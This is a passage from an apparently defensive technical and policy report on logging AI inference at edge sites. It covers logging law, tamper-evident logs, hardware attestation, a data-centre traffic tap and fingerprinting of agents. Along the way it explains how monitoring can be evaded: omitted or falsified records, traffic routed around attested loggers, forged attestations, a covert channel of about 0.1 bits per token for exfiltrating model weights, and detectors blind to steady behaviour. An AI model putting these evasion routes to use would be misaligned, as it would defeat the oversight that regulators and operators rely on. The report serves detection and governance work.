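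At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing the full 15.6 TB would cost about $310 a month. Backups and the indexes that make a log searchable might multiply that cost several times, but it would still be a minor expense for a company with 800 H100 chips. Bandwidth is no obstacle either, since each site writes 10 kilobytes of records a second, about as much data as a voice call.

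Storing content costs more than storing metadata, but not prohibitively so. Four kilobytes holds roughly 1,000 tokens of English text, and keeping that much for every request adds about $2,500 a month at the same price. The cost grows with request length. If agents raised the average to 10,000 tokens, 180 days of content would take up about 1.2 million gigabytes, while the metadata for each request would stay the same size. Expense is therefore a weak argument against per-request metadata for a provider of this kind, and the stronger objections concern privacy and security.

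### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26(6), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially those on data protection, can override this minimum.

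None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments from July, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to the wording of Articles 12 and 19.

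Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption could last a long time for edge devices, because a factory may use the same smart camera for a decade.

The logging duty depends on what a system is used for, not on its compute or location. A hospital's own server is covered if it ranks emergency patients by urgency. The campus server in the SWARM-LLM example would not be covered while it answered helpdesk questions, but it would be if the university used it to grade exams. The invented provider's general assistant would normally not be covered, despite its 10 million accounts. Someone who runs a model on a phone for private purposes would not be covered either, because the Act's definition of a deployer, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's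 *Article 12* page, excludes personal, non-professional use.

Even where the duty applies, it doesn't guarantee a log that analysts could search for coordination. Article 12 requires records of events relevant to identifying risks or major changes in the system, monitoring it after sale and supervising its operation. As appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* guide notes, the Act doesn't specify which data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a watch list. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Of these items, only the time is also among the ten fields.

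According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current systems typically log inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that these logs are inadequate for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor supervision, which they don't capture. The list also lacks accounts and network addresses, which matter for detecting coordination. A company might therefore satisfy Article 12 and still be unable to tell whether two requests came from the same person.

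The July amendments also let the Commission's AI Office, in cases within its competence, order a company to retain all the data the office considers necessary for checking compliance. The office can therefore preserve particular logs during an investigation, but an order can't recover records that the company never made or has already deleted.

China's rule is much broader. The *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (translated by CSET, 2026), in the version in force since January 1, 2026, requires network operators to monitor the state of their networks, record security incidents and keep the relevant logs for at least six months. A network is any system of computers or other terminals that handles information according to set rules, and its "operator" may be its owner, manager or a company that provides services through it. These definitions cover an edge site in China and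 a server on an office network, and read literally, they might also cover a household with two computers.

However, the obligation covers "network logs", which would normally show connections and addresses, and perhaps times, but not the model, token counts or refusals. The law also requires companies that offer services such as internet access, online publishing or instant messaging to obtain their users' true identities. If this extends to an AI service, the account field is far more informative than it is where users can register with only an email address.

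Other Chinese rules both require and restrict logging. A provider may omit the visible label from AI-generated content at a user's request, but must then keep logs about the recipient for at least six months, according to *China Releases Laws to Mandate Labelling of AIGC*, a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer. Article 11 of China's measures on generative AI (available in translation from CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law) prohibits providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or illegally retaining inputs and usage records that can identify a user. A Chinese provider would therefore need a legal basis for keeping an identifiable log of every request, and the six-month rule for network logs may not provide one.

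Technical standards such as ISO/IEC 24970, which covers logging in AI systems, may eventually fill in some of the detail that these laws leave out. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* page describes the standard's scope as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. The standard isn't specific to high-risk systems or large computers, so an edge operator could adopt it, but compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

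ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to Smith (2026) in *Two standards, one architecture*, and the *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards body, already dates it 2026. A separate European standard, prEN 18229-1, was still at public enquiry. Smith explains that the European standards link the international work to the AI Act, so a company that follows them can be legally presumed to comply with the Act. These standards are due later, in May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*) and June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*).

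### Logging on small devices

Storage is rarely a problem on a phone. Someone who sends a local model 17 requests a day would produce about 1.5 megabytes of records in 180 days, which is less than the size of a photograph. Storage is harder to manage on machines that run a model continuously. A camera that analyses 30 frames a second would produce 2.6 million records a day, or 1.3 GB, nearly all of them for frames in which nothing happened.

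Logging software is a burden too. According to Zhang, the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that gathers and forwards logs, uses 512 megabytes of memory and a full processor core. That is a quarter of the memory of the 2-gigabyte Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, for which Zhang designed an alternative called the Frugal Observability Governor. The governor sits inside a device's software and applies three rules to each message:

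1. If the message is anomalous, record it.
2. If the message differs from the previous one, record it, but record no more than five such changes a minute.
3. Otherwise, record nothing.

Zhang tested the governor on a laptop in five two-minute trials, using one simulated temperature reading per second. About a tenth of the readings were artificially high. One version of the governor flagged any reading above 27 °C as anomalous. Another flagged readings more than two standard deviations from the average of the last 20.

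| Method | Average log size | Change from full log | Anomalies recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 29,815 bytes | none | 91.9% |
| Random 10 percent sample | 1,444 bytes | 95% smaller | 7.2% |
| Governor, fixed limit | 3,458 bytes | 88% smaller | 91.9% |
| Governor, self-adjusting | 4,356 bytes | 85% smaller | 75.2% |
| OpenTelemetry | 44,334 bytes | 49% larger | 93.7% |

The savings are large, but the test was small. Each trial contained only about 11 anomalies, and nobody ran the software on a Raspberry Pi. The full log also missed 8 percent of the anomalies, which is odd because it should contain everything. Zhang attributes this to random variation in short trials. The self-adjusting version did worse than the fixed one partly because frequent anomalies raised the average it compared new readings with.

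This design is sensible for a failing sensor, but it would discard most of the evidence of coordinated accounts. The governor keeps what is unusual in a single stream, but a covert group's requests may be unusual only in relation to one another. Each of the invented provider's sites handles 1,200 requests a minute. Under the same budget, a site would keep five ordinary requests and drop the rest, including almost all of the hidden group's.

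The provider could save space by keeping every record for one account in ten, chosen by the account code so that all 100 sites select the same accounts. This would take about 1.6 TB over 180 days and preserve the complete histories of around 100 of the 1,000 secretly controlled accounts, which analysts could compare in full. A group of 20 would leave only about two histories and would probably escape detection. Keeping one request in ten at random would take the same space but wouldn't help much. Each of the 1,000 accounts would leave fewer than two records a day, and when two of them acted in the same second, both records would survive only one time in a hundred.

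A device that records only its own requests can't make this comparison, because it sees only one user. The comparison requires records from many devices, but these can be useful without containing any text. In *Fingerprinting AI Applications and Phases in Edge-Assisted Distributed Learning and Inference*, Oyaniyi, Mallik and colleagues logged packet counts, data volumes, transfer speeds and delays on three small Nvidia Jetson computers. These measurements were enough to separate training from inference without error in their tests. Even a very weak device could send such a summary once an hour, but the owner of a personal device could edit or delete the file before sending it.

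## Making edge logs trustworthy

A logging duty makes operators collect evidence that may count against them. A phone owner who edits the log before sending it is an extreme case of this problem. The invented provider earns money from the 1,000 secretly controlled accounts, and a regulator that discovered the accounts might fine the provider. Its staff might even be working with whoever controls the accounts. They could change the accounts' records afterwards, write false ones from the start, or write none.

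A regulator therefore needs a log that is unaltered, truthful and complete. A log is unaltered if nobody has changed or removed a record since the operator wrote it. It is truthful if every record describes a real request correctly, and complete if every request has a record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows the distinction between truth and completeness from an international auditing standard, under which auditors check separately whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded.

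### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Cryptography can show that a log is unaltered. Suppose Site 41 writes four records, $R_1$ to $R_4$, and $R_2$ comes from the hidden group. The simplest protection is a hash chain. In the version that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the logging program hashes each record together with the previous hash, and starts from a fixed word because the first record has no predecessor:

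$$h_1 = H(\text{GENESIS}, R_1), \quad h_2 = H(h_1, R_2), \quad h_3 = H(h_2, R_3), \quad h_4 = H(h_3, R_4)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, which always outputs 32 bytes. If the operator later deletes or edits $R_2$, an auditor who recalculates the chain will get a different $h_4$.

This works only if somebody else already holds the original $h_4$. Otherwise the operator can change $R_2$, recalculate everything after it and present a chain with no visible fault. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, protects cloud logs with hashes, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that users have to trust Amazon, which is no help if Amazon is a party to the dispute. The operator therefore has to give an outsider the latest hash at regular intervals, as a checkpoint.

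Checking one record in a chain means recalculating the chain, which is slow for a long log. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs, and then hashing the results in pairs:

$$a_i = H(R_i), \quad b_{12} = H(a_1, a_2), \quad b_{34} = H(a_3, a_4), \quad \text{root} = H(b_{12}, b_{34})$$

The operator gives the regulator only the root. To prove later that $R_3$ is in the log, it supplies $R_3$, $a_4$ and $b_{12}$. The regulator calculates $a_3$, then $b_{34}$, then the root, and compares the result with the root it holds. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for the provider's 172.8 million daily records needs 28 hashes, or 896 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. Web browsers already depend on logs of this kind for security, and according to *Right to History* (2026) these logs protect billions of website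 certificates. If all 100 sites sent the regulator a root every hour, the roots would total about 77 kilobytes a day.

Both methods would catch an operator that removed $R_2$ after handing over the root. They would not catch an operator that recorded $R_2$ under an innocent customer's account code, because the hashes would match the false record. They would also miss an operator that never wrote $R_2$, because a chain of $R_1$, $R_3$ and $R_4$ is valid.

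### Why the log needs a second writer

Zhao proves that cryptography on the operator's own records can't establish that none are missing. The proof compares two histories. In the first, the site handled three requests and recorded them all. In the second, it handled four but recorded only the same three. The log is identical in both, so any test that reads only the log must give the same answer, and "complete" would be wrong for the second. Somebody the operator doesn't control has to keep a second record that would reveal the missing request.

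Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and record what they do. In 14 runs, they made one harness omit the model's reply from its record, and in another 14 they made it insert a sentence the model never produced. The harness's hash chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. Careful reading was also unreliable. When the researchers altered 115 records in one place each, the AI examiner with the fewest false alarms flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the clean ones. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37 percent and 10 percent respectively.

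The researchers then compared the records with a ledger that their test environment kept outside the harness. In one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records. It also found unplanned losses in 19 of 28 runs, where SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had dropped some of the model's requests to use tools. The experiment tested agents, not inference services. The researchers controlled the whole environment, so the harness could not bypass the ledger, but a regulator would not have that control.

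An inference service has no obvious second writer. Customers could keep signed receipts for their requests, and honest ones might complain if a receipt didn't match the log. But a hidden group that benefits from an omission from the log would stay silent. The company that carries the provider's internet traffic is more independent, but encryption hides the account and the model, so it sees only the time and size of each transmission. That leaves two technical candidates, the chip itself and a device on the network cable.

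### What the hardware can vouch for

A trusted execution environment prevents even the machine's administrator from reading or changing a program's memory. It can prove to outsiders which software it loaded by providing a signed statement called an attestation. A regulator could approve a logging program and require operators to run it, with the model, in such an environment.

The hardware measures the software at launch by hashing it. On AMD chips, a separate security processor signs this measurement with a key whose certificate traces back to AMD. Nvidia's data-centre chips can produce a similar report about themselves. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the graphics chip releases the keys for its encrypted session only after the whole chain of signatures has been verified. The regulator, or anyone else with the manufacturer's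 certificates, verifies the signatures and compares the measurement with the approved program's.

Attestation makes a log more trustworthy, because the approved program counts the tokens and identifies the model without relying on the operator. If the program also numbers its records, a deleted record leaves a gap in the sequence. But the regulator still has to trust the things that attestation depends on. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, lists these as the chip's design and manufacture, AMD's handling of its keys, the security processor's own software and the service that distributes certificates. It also notes that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct, so an approved logging program with a bug would still pass.

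Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, is another weak point in small devices. In the Mali graphics processors found in many phones, it has privileged access to protected memory. *FAARM* (2025) describes an earlier attack that used malicious firmware to break that memory's protection, and warns that such firmware could silently change a model's answers.

The most important assumption at the edge is that whoever holds the machine won't tamper with its hardware. AMD's system requires users to trust the physical host in this way, even though in the cloud the host is usually the same company whose software they have chosen not to trust. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that someone with physical access can expose the protected memory, which on some Intel systems contains the key that signs attestations. An operator with that key could forge a report that the approved logging program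 was running when it wasn't. Staff or visitors might notice the tampering in a large data centre, but a cabinet in a telecom building may have only one technician.

A log can be incomplete even if nobody breaks the hardware, because an attested program records only the requests that reach it, and the operator can send the hidden group's requests to another server. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar system for grading grant applications, where the verifier can compare the graded file with the original that the funding agency already holds. A verifier of chatbot logs can't make this comparison, because no agency holds a copy of every question sent to a chatbot.

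### A tap on every cable

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a second writer for an entire data centre. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the design, which is meant for agreements between states that don't trust each other. The "prover" operates the data centre and wants to show that it ran no undeclared work. The "verifier" checks this without learning the prover's secrets. The design works as follows:

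1. Traffic from outside arrives encrypted, and a gateway decrypts it.
2. A device between this gateway and the AI chips intercepts everything that goes in or out. It overwrites parts of each packet's header, such as port numbers, that could carry a hidden message. It also sends packets on at fixed intervals, so that their timing can't carry one either.
3. The device hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends the verifier only the hashes. A passive optical splitter gives the prover a copy of this transmission, so the prover can confirm that nothing else leaks out.
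4. The prover stores the full text and keeps an index of which requests and answers belong to each hash.
5. The verifier later picks a hash. The prover sends the matching text to a separate secure facility, which runs the model again, rebuilds the packets and compares the hashes. The verifier learns whether they match but doesn't see the text.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token in each, and two answers contain 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash starts at token 31 of the second answer. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the prover has to produce both requests. After the prover passes enough challenges, the verifier can be fairly confident that the chips had no time left for hidden work.

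Neither side has to trust the other's processors. For example, when the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a value before revealing it, and the device combines the two values.

The cost estimates assume 100,000 Nvidia chips producing a total of 200 million tokens a second. In the least efficient case, every token travels in its own 200-byte message, and the prover stores about 1,260 petabytes of text a year. Hard drives to hold that text would cost about €22.5 million, which is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre by the paper's estimate. The hashes would take up another 200 petabytes, though hashing larger groups of packets would greatly reduce this. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They have not yet built one and say the design still needs testing in practice.

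The design also has a substantial leak. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so a model run twice may not produce exactly the same text, and the verifier has to tolerate small deviations. A dishonest prover could use them to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Across 200,000 busy chips, this comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making inference more repeatable could close most of this leak. The prover could also send about another kilobit a day by faking hardware failures.

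The design also doesn't prevent hidden messages in incoming requests or detect chips that the prover keeps somewhere else. It relies on inspectors to monitor the building, because a radio link or an extra cable would bypass the device. It doesn't show whether the declared work was lawful.

### Would the tap work at a small site?

For a logging duty, the list of hashes could be the missing second record. The provider would give the regulator the Merkle root of its log, and the regulator would then challenge hashes at random and ask for the log entry behind each one. Suppose each hash covers one answer and the provider has left out all 17,300 of the hidden group's daily requests. These make up one request in 10,000, so the chance of finding at least one with $n$ random challenges is

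$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

About 30,000 challenges would give a 95 percent chance. Those challenges would make up less than 0.02 percent of the day's requests.

The equipment could easily handle the traffic. If a typical answer has 280 visible tokens, a site that handles 20 requests a second sends out 5,600 tokens a second. Even at 200 bytes per token, this is about 9 megabits a second, well below the 39 megabits a second that the paper's simulation handled in Python, a relatively slow programming language. A year of output, about 35 terabytes, would fit on two large hard drives costing roughly €1,000 in total.

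The hidden channel in the model's answers is also much smaller, but it may matter more. At 0.1 bits per token, a site could leak at most 560 bits a second, so leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 450 years. A covert campaign, however, only needs to send text. The group's 173 daily answers at each site come to about 0.2 megabytes, and the channel could carry 6 megabytes a day. A complicit provider could in principle hide all of the group's answers inside its answers to other customers, although someone would have to collect them at the other end.

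Bypassing the gateway with another cable would be much easier, and this is the main reason to doubt that the design suits the edge. Inspectors could watch one large data centre continuously, but the invented provider has 100 sites. Many edge sites are in telecom buildings, which may be full of other companies' cables and radio equipment. An inspector who visited twice a year could check the seals on a gateway, but not what happened between visits.

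Another limitation is that the design hashes the contents of packets but not the connection data, so it wouldn't confirm the network prefix. It would confirm the account only if the request still carried the account's name or key after passing the gateway. A provider could therefore record every request and still spread the hidden group's traffic over invented accounts. The provider would also have to store everyone's conversations to answer a challenge, which defeats the purpose of a metadata-only log.

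Such a tap could be worth its cost at a few large sites. At small ones, a regulator will probably have to settle for attested logging software, hourly Merkle roots and occasional inspections. These would make it hard to alter old records and risky to run unapproved software, but they would not prove that a log was complete.

### How the mechanisms hold up against different adversaries

How much this matters depends on who might cheat. Ansari rated each of the twenty governance mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the model's developer, the operator, the user and someone who retrains the model. Each mechanism could be adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable. For users and operators, the number rated adequate was:

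| Adversary's capability | Against a user | Against an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High (state-level) | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The mechanisms cover low-capability users best because companies built many of them to control their own customers. Against a state-level operator, seventeen are inadequate and three offer partial coverage. In most cases, this is because such an operator runs models on its own infrastructure, where no outside platform counts its tokens, checks its identity or filters its output.

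The partial ratings went to attestation, cryptographic signing of an agent's tool calls, and rate limits. Attestation and signing depend on keys that are hard to forge, although a state might steal them. Rate limits still have some effect because an operator that wants to reach many customers may need someone else's platform. The attestation rating also assumes that inference services will start to offer it, which none of the four companies in the sample yet did. The two adequate ratings against a medium-capability operator also went to attestation and signing, so only cryptographic protection lasts as operators become more capable.

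Nobody else has checked Ansari's adversary ratings. The second rater mentioned earlier judged only how ready seven of the mechanisms were for use, and even there the evidence of agreement is thin. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven mechanisms, one changed rating would have moved the higher figure by about 0.13. Another expert might well fill in the 240 cells of the adversary table differently. The general pattern is more believable than any single rating, because it follows from who controls the machine.

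### Open models on private machines

The hardest case is someone running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, on a workstation at home, which doesn't require a state's resources. Ansari treats this as a gap in coverage and does not rate it, since the user doesn't go through a provider. The compute estimates showed that one such machine might be enough for a campaign with 10,000 accounts, and only the owner would write to any log kept on it.

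Governments could instead put the requirement on the hardware. Ansari regards controls on chips as the fallback when a model runs without any supervising network. For example, a chip could measure and report its own workload. To catch a small campaign, however, this would have to apply to gaming cards, and people already own millions of cards without such a feature. A chip also has no information about accounts, so its report could hardly distinguish a covert campaign from a student's chatbot. Attestation is weakest when the owner has unlimited time alone with the device, as would be the case here.

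Sellers could keep a register of who buys powerful cards, much as the US remote-access rule expects exporters to investigate their customers. This is reasonable for an order of several hundred data-centre chips. For single cards, the register would be a long list of gamers, designers and researchers, and would soon be out of date because people resell their cards. Even an accurate register would show who owned a card but not how they used it. Requiring websites that distribute models to keep similar records would come too late for models people have already downloaded, since anyone with a copy can pass it on.

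A third approach is to monitor the output where it appears. A campaign meant to persuade the public has to publish its messages somewhere, and a social media company can compare the accounts that post them without knowing which model wrote the text or where it ran. This approach is closer to what Schroeder and colleagues proposed. But each company sees only its own service, and a group can spread its accounts over several. Encrypted messages, email fraud and software written for an attack may never appear on a public platform. The company would also be monitoring people's speech, including that of genuine political movements.

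The last option is to impose no duty on private machines. This spares hobbyists and small firms from keeping records of little evidential value. The objection is that careful wrongdoers could avoid observation in an obvious way, by using private machines, while honest customers of large providers would still be observed. Private machines also become more attractive to wrongdoers as open models improve, and Ansari cites work suggesting that these models are approaching the abilities of the most advanced systems.

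Exempting private machines and relying on platforms to find influence campaigns seems the least bad choice. Requiring home users to keep logs would create many records about innocent people, and the few users with something to hide could falsify theirs. However, this approach would miss most harmful uses that produce no public output.

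## Fingerprinting a single client

A log lists requests by account code, but a covert group can open as many accounts as it likes. Analysts therefore look for traits that stay the same when a client switches accounts. Together, these traits form a behavioural fingerprint, which might show that two accounts use the same program, that a client has changed its habits or, much more rarely, that a particular machine sent a request.

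### From records to a score

Sánchez Sánchez, Jorquera Valero and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Device Behavior Fingerprinting*, divide the field into identification, which compares a client with stored profiles, and misbehaviour detection, which usually compares it with its own normal behaviour. The invented provider could use much the same procedure for both:

1. Group an account's records into sessions, for example by starting a new session after 30 minutes of silence.
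2. Turn each session into a row of numbers, called features, such as the average gap between requests or the share of requests with a tool call.
3. Compare the row with profiles of known programs, or with the account's earlier sessions.
4. Output a score, and flag the session if the score exceeds a set limit.

A common anomaly score for a session is the negative logarithm of how probable its features are in normal traffic. If one in ten normal sessions has similar features, the score is −ln(0.1), or 2.3. If one in a thousand does, the score is 6.9.

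Scores from short sessions are unreliable. The provider's average account sends 17 requests a day, perhaps in three or four sessions, and one interruption, such as a phone call, can change the average gap between five requests a lot.

### What an edge operator can see

Anyone watching the encrypted connection can see some of a client's traits, but only the operator that decrypts the request can see others. The ten-field record described earlier contains some of these traits.

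| Trait | Someone watching the encrypted link | The edge operator | In the ten-field record |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the client opens the connection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web request headers | No | Yes | Only the client software |
| Timing and bursts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token counts | Roughly, from packet sizes | Yes | Yes |
| Order of actions | Partly, from traffic patterns | Yes, if tool calls pass through its service | Partly |
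| Mouse and keyboard use | No | Only on its own web pages | No |
| Hardware traits | Rarely | Only with software on the device | No |

Most web traffic uses an encryption protocol called TLS. The client starts each connection with an unencrypted message, the ClientHello, which lists the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference, and optional extensions. Programs built on different software libraries send different lists. JA3, a widely used fingerprint, is a hash of the main parts of this message. Chrome now shuffles its extensions, which changes its JA3 hash from one connection to the next, so the newer JA4 sorts them before hashing.

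A JA4 fingerprint would add about 36 bytes to each record, which would fit within the 500-byte allowance. It is harder to fake than the client software field, but it describes only the machine that opened the connection. If a campus gateway forwards students' questions to a cloud model, the cloud company sees the gateway's fingerprint, not those of the students' laptops.

Web request headers travel inside the encrypted connection. They include the browser's name, the preferred language and the reason for the request. A program can easily fake one header, but it's harder to keep all of them consistent with one another and with the ClientHello.

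Encryption doesn't hide when requests are sent. A program may send one exactly every 30 seconds, which few people would do. However, network delays blur this pattern, and a careful programmer can add random pauses.

Token counts are specific to language models. *Web Technologies Security in the AI Era* (Hosain, Shuvo and colleagues, 2025) gives a non-exhaustive list of traits that a content delivery network, which serves web traffic from many local sites, can use for detection. The list includes timing, headers and sequences of requests, but not token counts, which could still be useful. For example, a program that puts the same 400-token instruction before every question will never send a request of fewer than 400 tokens. How well token counts separate real clients appears to be an open question.

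The order of actions is better evidence of purpose than any single action. Reading a file, summarising it and sending the summary to an outside address are each ordinary tool calls, but together they may amount to theft.

### An alert for a change in habits

Hosain and colleagues give a simple method for comparing a client with its own past. It keeps an exponentially weighted average of the request rate, in which recent days count most, and measures how far the newest value is from that average:

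$$m_t = \alpha r_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}, \qquad z_t = \frac{r_t - m_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $r_t$ is the number of requests on day $t$, $m_t$ is the running average, $\alpha$ is the weight of the newest day and $\sigma_t$ is the usual day-to-day variation. The system raises an alert when $z_t$ exceeds a limit $\gamma$.

Suppose an account averages 17 requests a day with a usual variation of 4, and the provider sets $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\gamma$ to 3. One day the account sends 47 requests. The average rises to 0.2 × 47 + 0.8 × 17 = 23, and the score is (47 − 23) / 4 = 6, which is twice the limit of 3.

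The average in this formula already includes the new day, which lowers the score by a fifth. Using the previous average of 17 instead would give a score of 7.5. The difference matters little here, but including the new day in $\sigma_t$ as well would be a serious mistake. With the same weighting, the surge would raise the variation from 4 to about 12.5 and reduce the score to 1.9. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the score could never exceed 2, however large the surge, so the alert would never go off. Analysts should therefore calculate the variation, and preferably the average too, from earlier days only.

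The test also misses slow growth. If the account adds two requests every day and the usual variation stays at 4, the score levels off at 2, even as the account grows from 17 requests a day to 77 in a month. Hosain and colleagues suggest combining the average with CUSUM, a running total of deviations, which can detect a long series of small increases.

Either method could reveal that somebody has stolen an account or put it to a new use, but both would miss the provider's 1,000 secretly controlled accounts, because those have sent a steady 17 requests a day since they opened.

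### Telling agents, crawlers and people apart

Comparing a client with known profiles can work even if the client never changes its habits. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, tested this with MARK, a system that runs on a website to recognise its visitors. They built pages with small tasks, such as a button that appears only when the mouse hovers over a panel. Six AI web agents (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) each worked through the pages 30 times. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three traditional crawlers, which follow links and copy pages, made 30 visits each.

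MARK recorded the timing of requests, the ClientHello and related connection settings, the headers, and the visitor's mouse and keyboard activity. The researchers trained a classifier made of many decision trees on 29 of the 30 rounds and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every round. They reported F1 scores, which combine how many of the visits given a label belong to it with how many visits of that kind the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1.

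| Features | F1, all ten kinds of visitor | F1, without the crawlers |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.852 | 0.793 |
| ClientHello and connection settings | 0.744 | 0.635 |
| Headers | 0.790 | 0.699 |
| Mouse and keyboard | not applicable | 1.000 |
| All combined | not applicable | 1.000 |

The right-hand column averages the published scores for the six agents and the human visitors. The crawlers are easy to recognise because their software is quite different from a browser. They don't run the script that records mouse and keyboard events, so the perfect combined score excludes them.

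The classifier told agents apart mainly by how they used the mouse and keyboard. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had nearly identical ClientHellos and headers, and the classifier never correctly identified Gemini from either, but the three agents moved the mouse and typed in slightly different ways. Some agents could also be detected from their headers. In 93 percent of AutoGen's requests, the headers were inconsistent about which browser it was using, and 89 percent of Browser Use's requests contained header combinations that a real browser wouldn't send.

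Some of these traits may come from the computer rather than the visitor. The agents fell into two groups by their preferred encryption method, which Kang and colleagues attribute to their host machines. All 30 people used the same laptop, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise it. When the researchers removed features that could reveal the source, the F1 score for recognising humans from connection settings fell from 0.966 to 0.836. The combined score stayed at 1, but sharing one screen and one pointing device may also have made the participants look more alike than the general public.

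An inference provider could collect mouse and keyboard data on its own chat page, but many of its customers connect through an API, where programs send text directly and produce no such data. For these customers, the provider would have to work quickly with only the weaker features. In MARK's tests, all the features together gave an F1 score above 0.6 after three requests, while timing alone stayed around 0.3 for the first 30. The provider's average account takes almost two days to send 30 requests.

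### Inferring what an agent is doing

Recognising an agent doesn't reveal what it is being used for, such as booking a train or attacking a website. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, studied how much an observer could infer about an agent's task from encrypted traffic on the user's side of the connection. They recorded 3,114 runs of coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on 20 tasks. Seventeen were legitimate, such as fixing software or checking scientific claims. The other three were writing attack code, trying to escape a restricted environment and breaking into a deliberately vulnerable web application.

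The researchers then tested 13 existing methods of traffic analysis, which could use packet sizes, directions and timing but not addresses or content. All 13 were more than 90 percent accurate at separating malicious runs from benign ones, but the test set had 189 benign runs and 20 malicious ones, so a method that called everything benign would also be 90 percent accurate. Recall, the share of malicious runs that a method finds, was below 50 percent for seven of the methods. The weakest found 3 of the 20. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, found 17 and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of the benign runs. With only 20 malicious runs, each one changes recall by five percentage points.

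Four methods caught nearly all the break-ins to the web application, which involve distinctive scanning and repeated connections, but they caught none of the attack-code or escape runs. An agent writing malicious code produces much the same traffic as one writing ordinary code.

Finer distinctions were harder. The best method was right 73 percent of the time when identifying which of five broad kinds of work an agent was doing. Accuracy ranged from 36 to 46 percent across eight methods for sorting the individual steps of a run into 47 groups, such as searching or installing software. Nearly all the correct answers came from the ten most common groups.

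When Li and colleagues gave the eight methods only the agents' traffic with the AI model, accuracy at recognising the kind of work rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points, and when they removed that traffic, it fell by 4.3 points. This is encouraging for inference operators, who see this most informative part of the traffic and also know the exact token counts.

#### Using the order of tool calls

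Tool-call records can reveal patterns that are not visible in packets. *AegisMCP* (Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for agents that control smart homes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an agent to find and use tools. A program between the agent and its tools records each tool call, each new tool server and each outgoing connection, but not the content. Every ten seconds, the detector arranges these events into a graph of which agent used which tool and where data went. It gives higher scores to long chains of calls, unfamiliar destinations and calls made soon after a new server is installed.

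The team tested it on one to two days of synthetic activity in a home with 19 simulated devices and one real camera. Attacks made up a tenth of the sessions, far more than one would expect in a real home. They used separate data to set each method's limit so that it would flag no more than 2 percent of normal sessions.

| Method | Attack sessions found at the 2% limit | Ranking score (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
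| AegisMCP | 55.7% | 0.985 |
| Graph model with separate settings for each kind of link | 32.9% | 0.828 |
| Sequence of tool calls | 22.8% | 0.944 |
| Network traffic only | 12.7% | 0.975 |
| Simple graph model | 0% | 0.735 |

The ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal session. The traffic-only method did almost as well as AegisMCP on this measure but found less than a quarter as many attacks at the 2 percent limit. A method with a good ranking score can therefore still perform poorly at the low false positive rates a provider would need.

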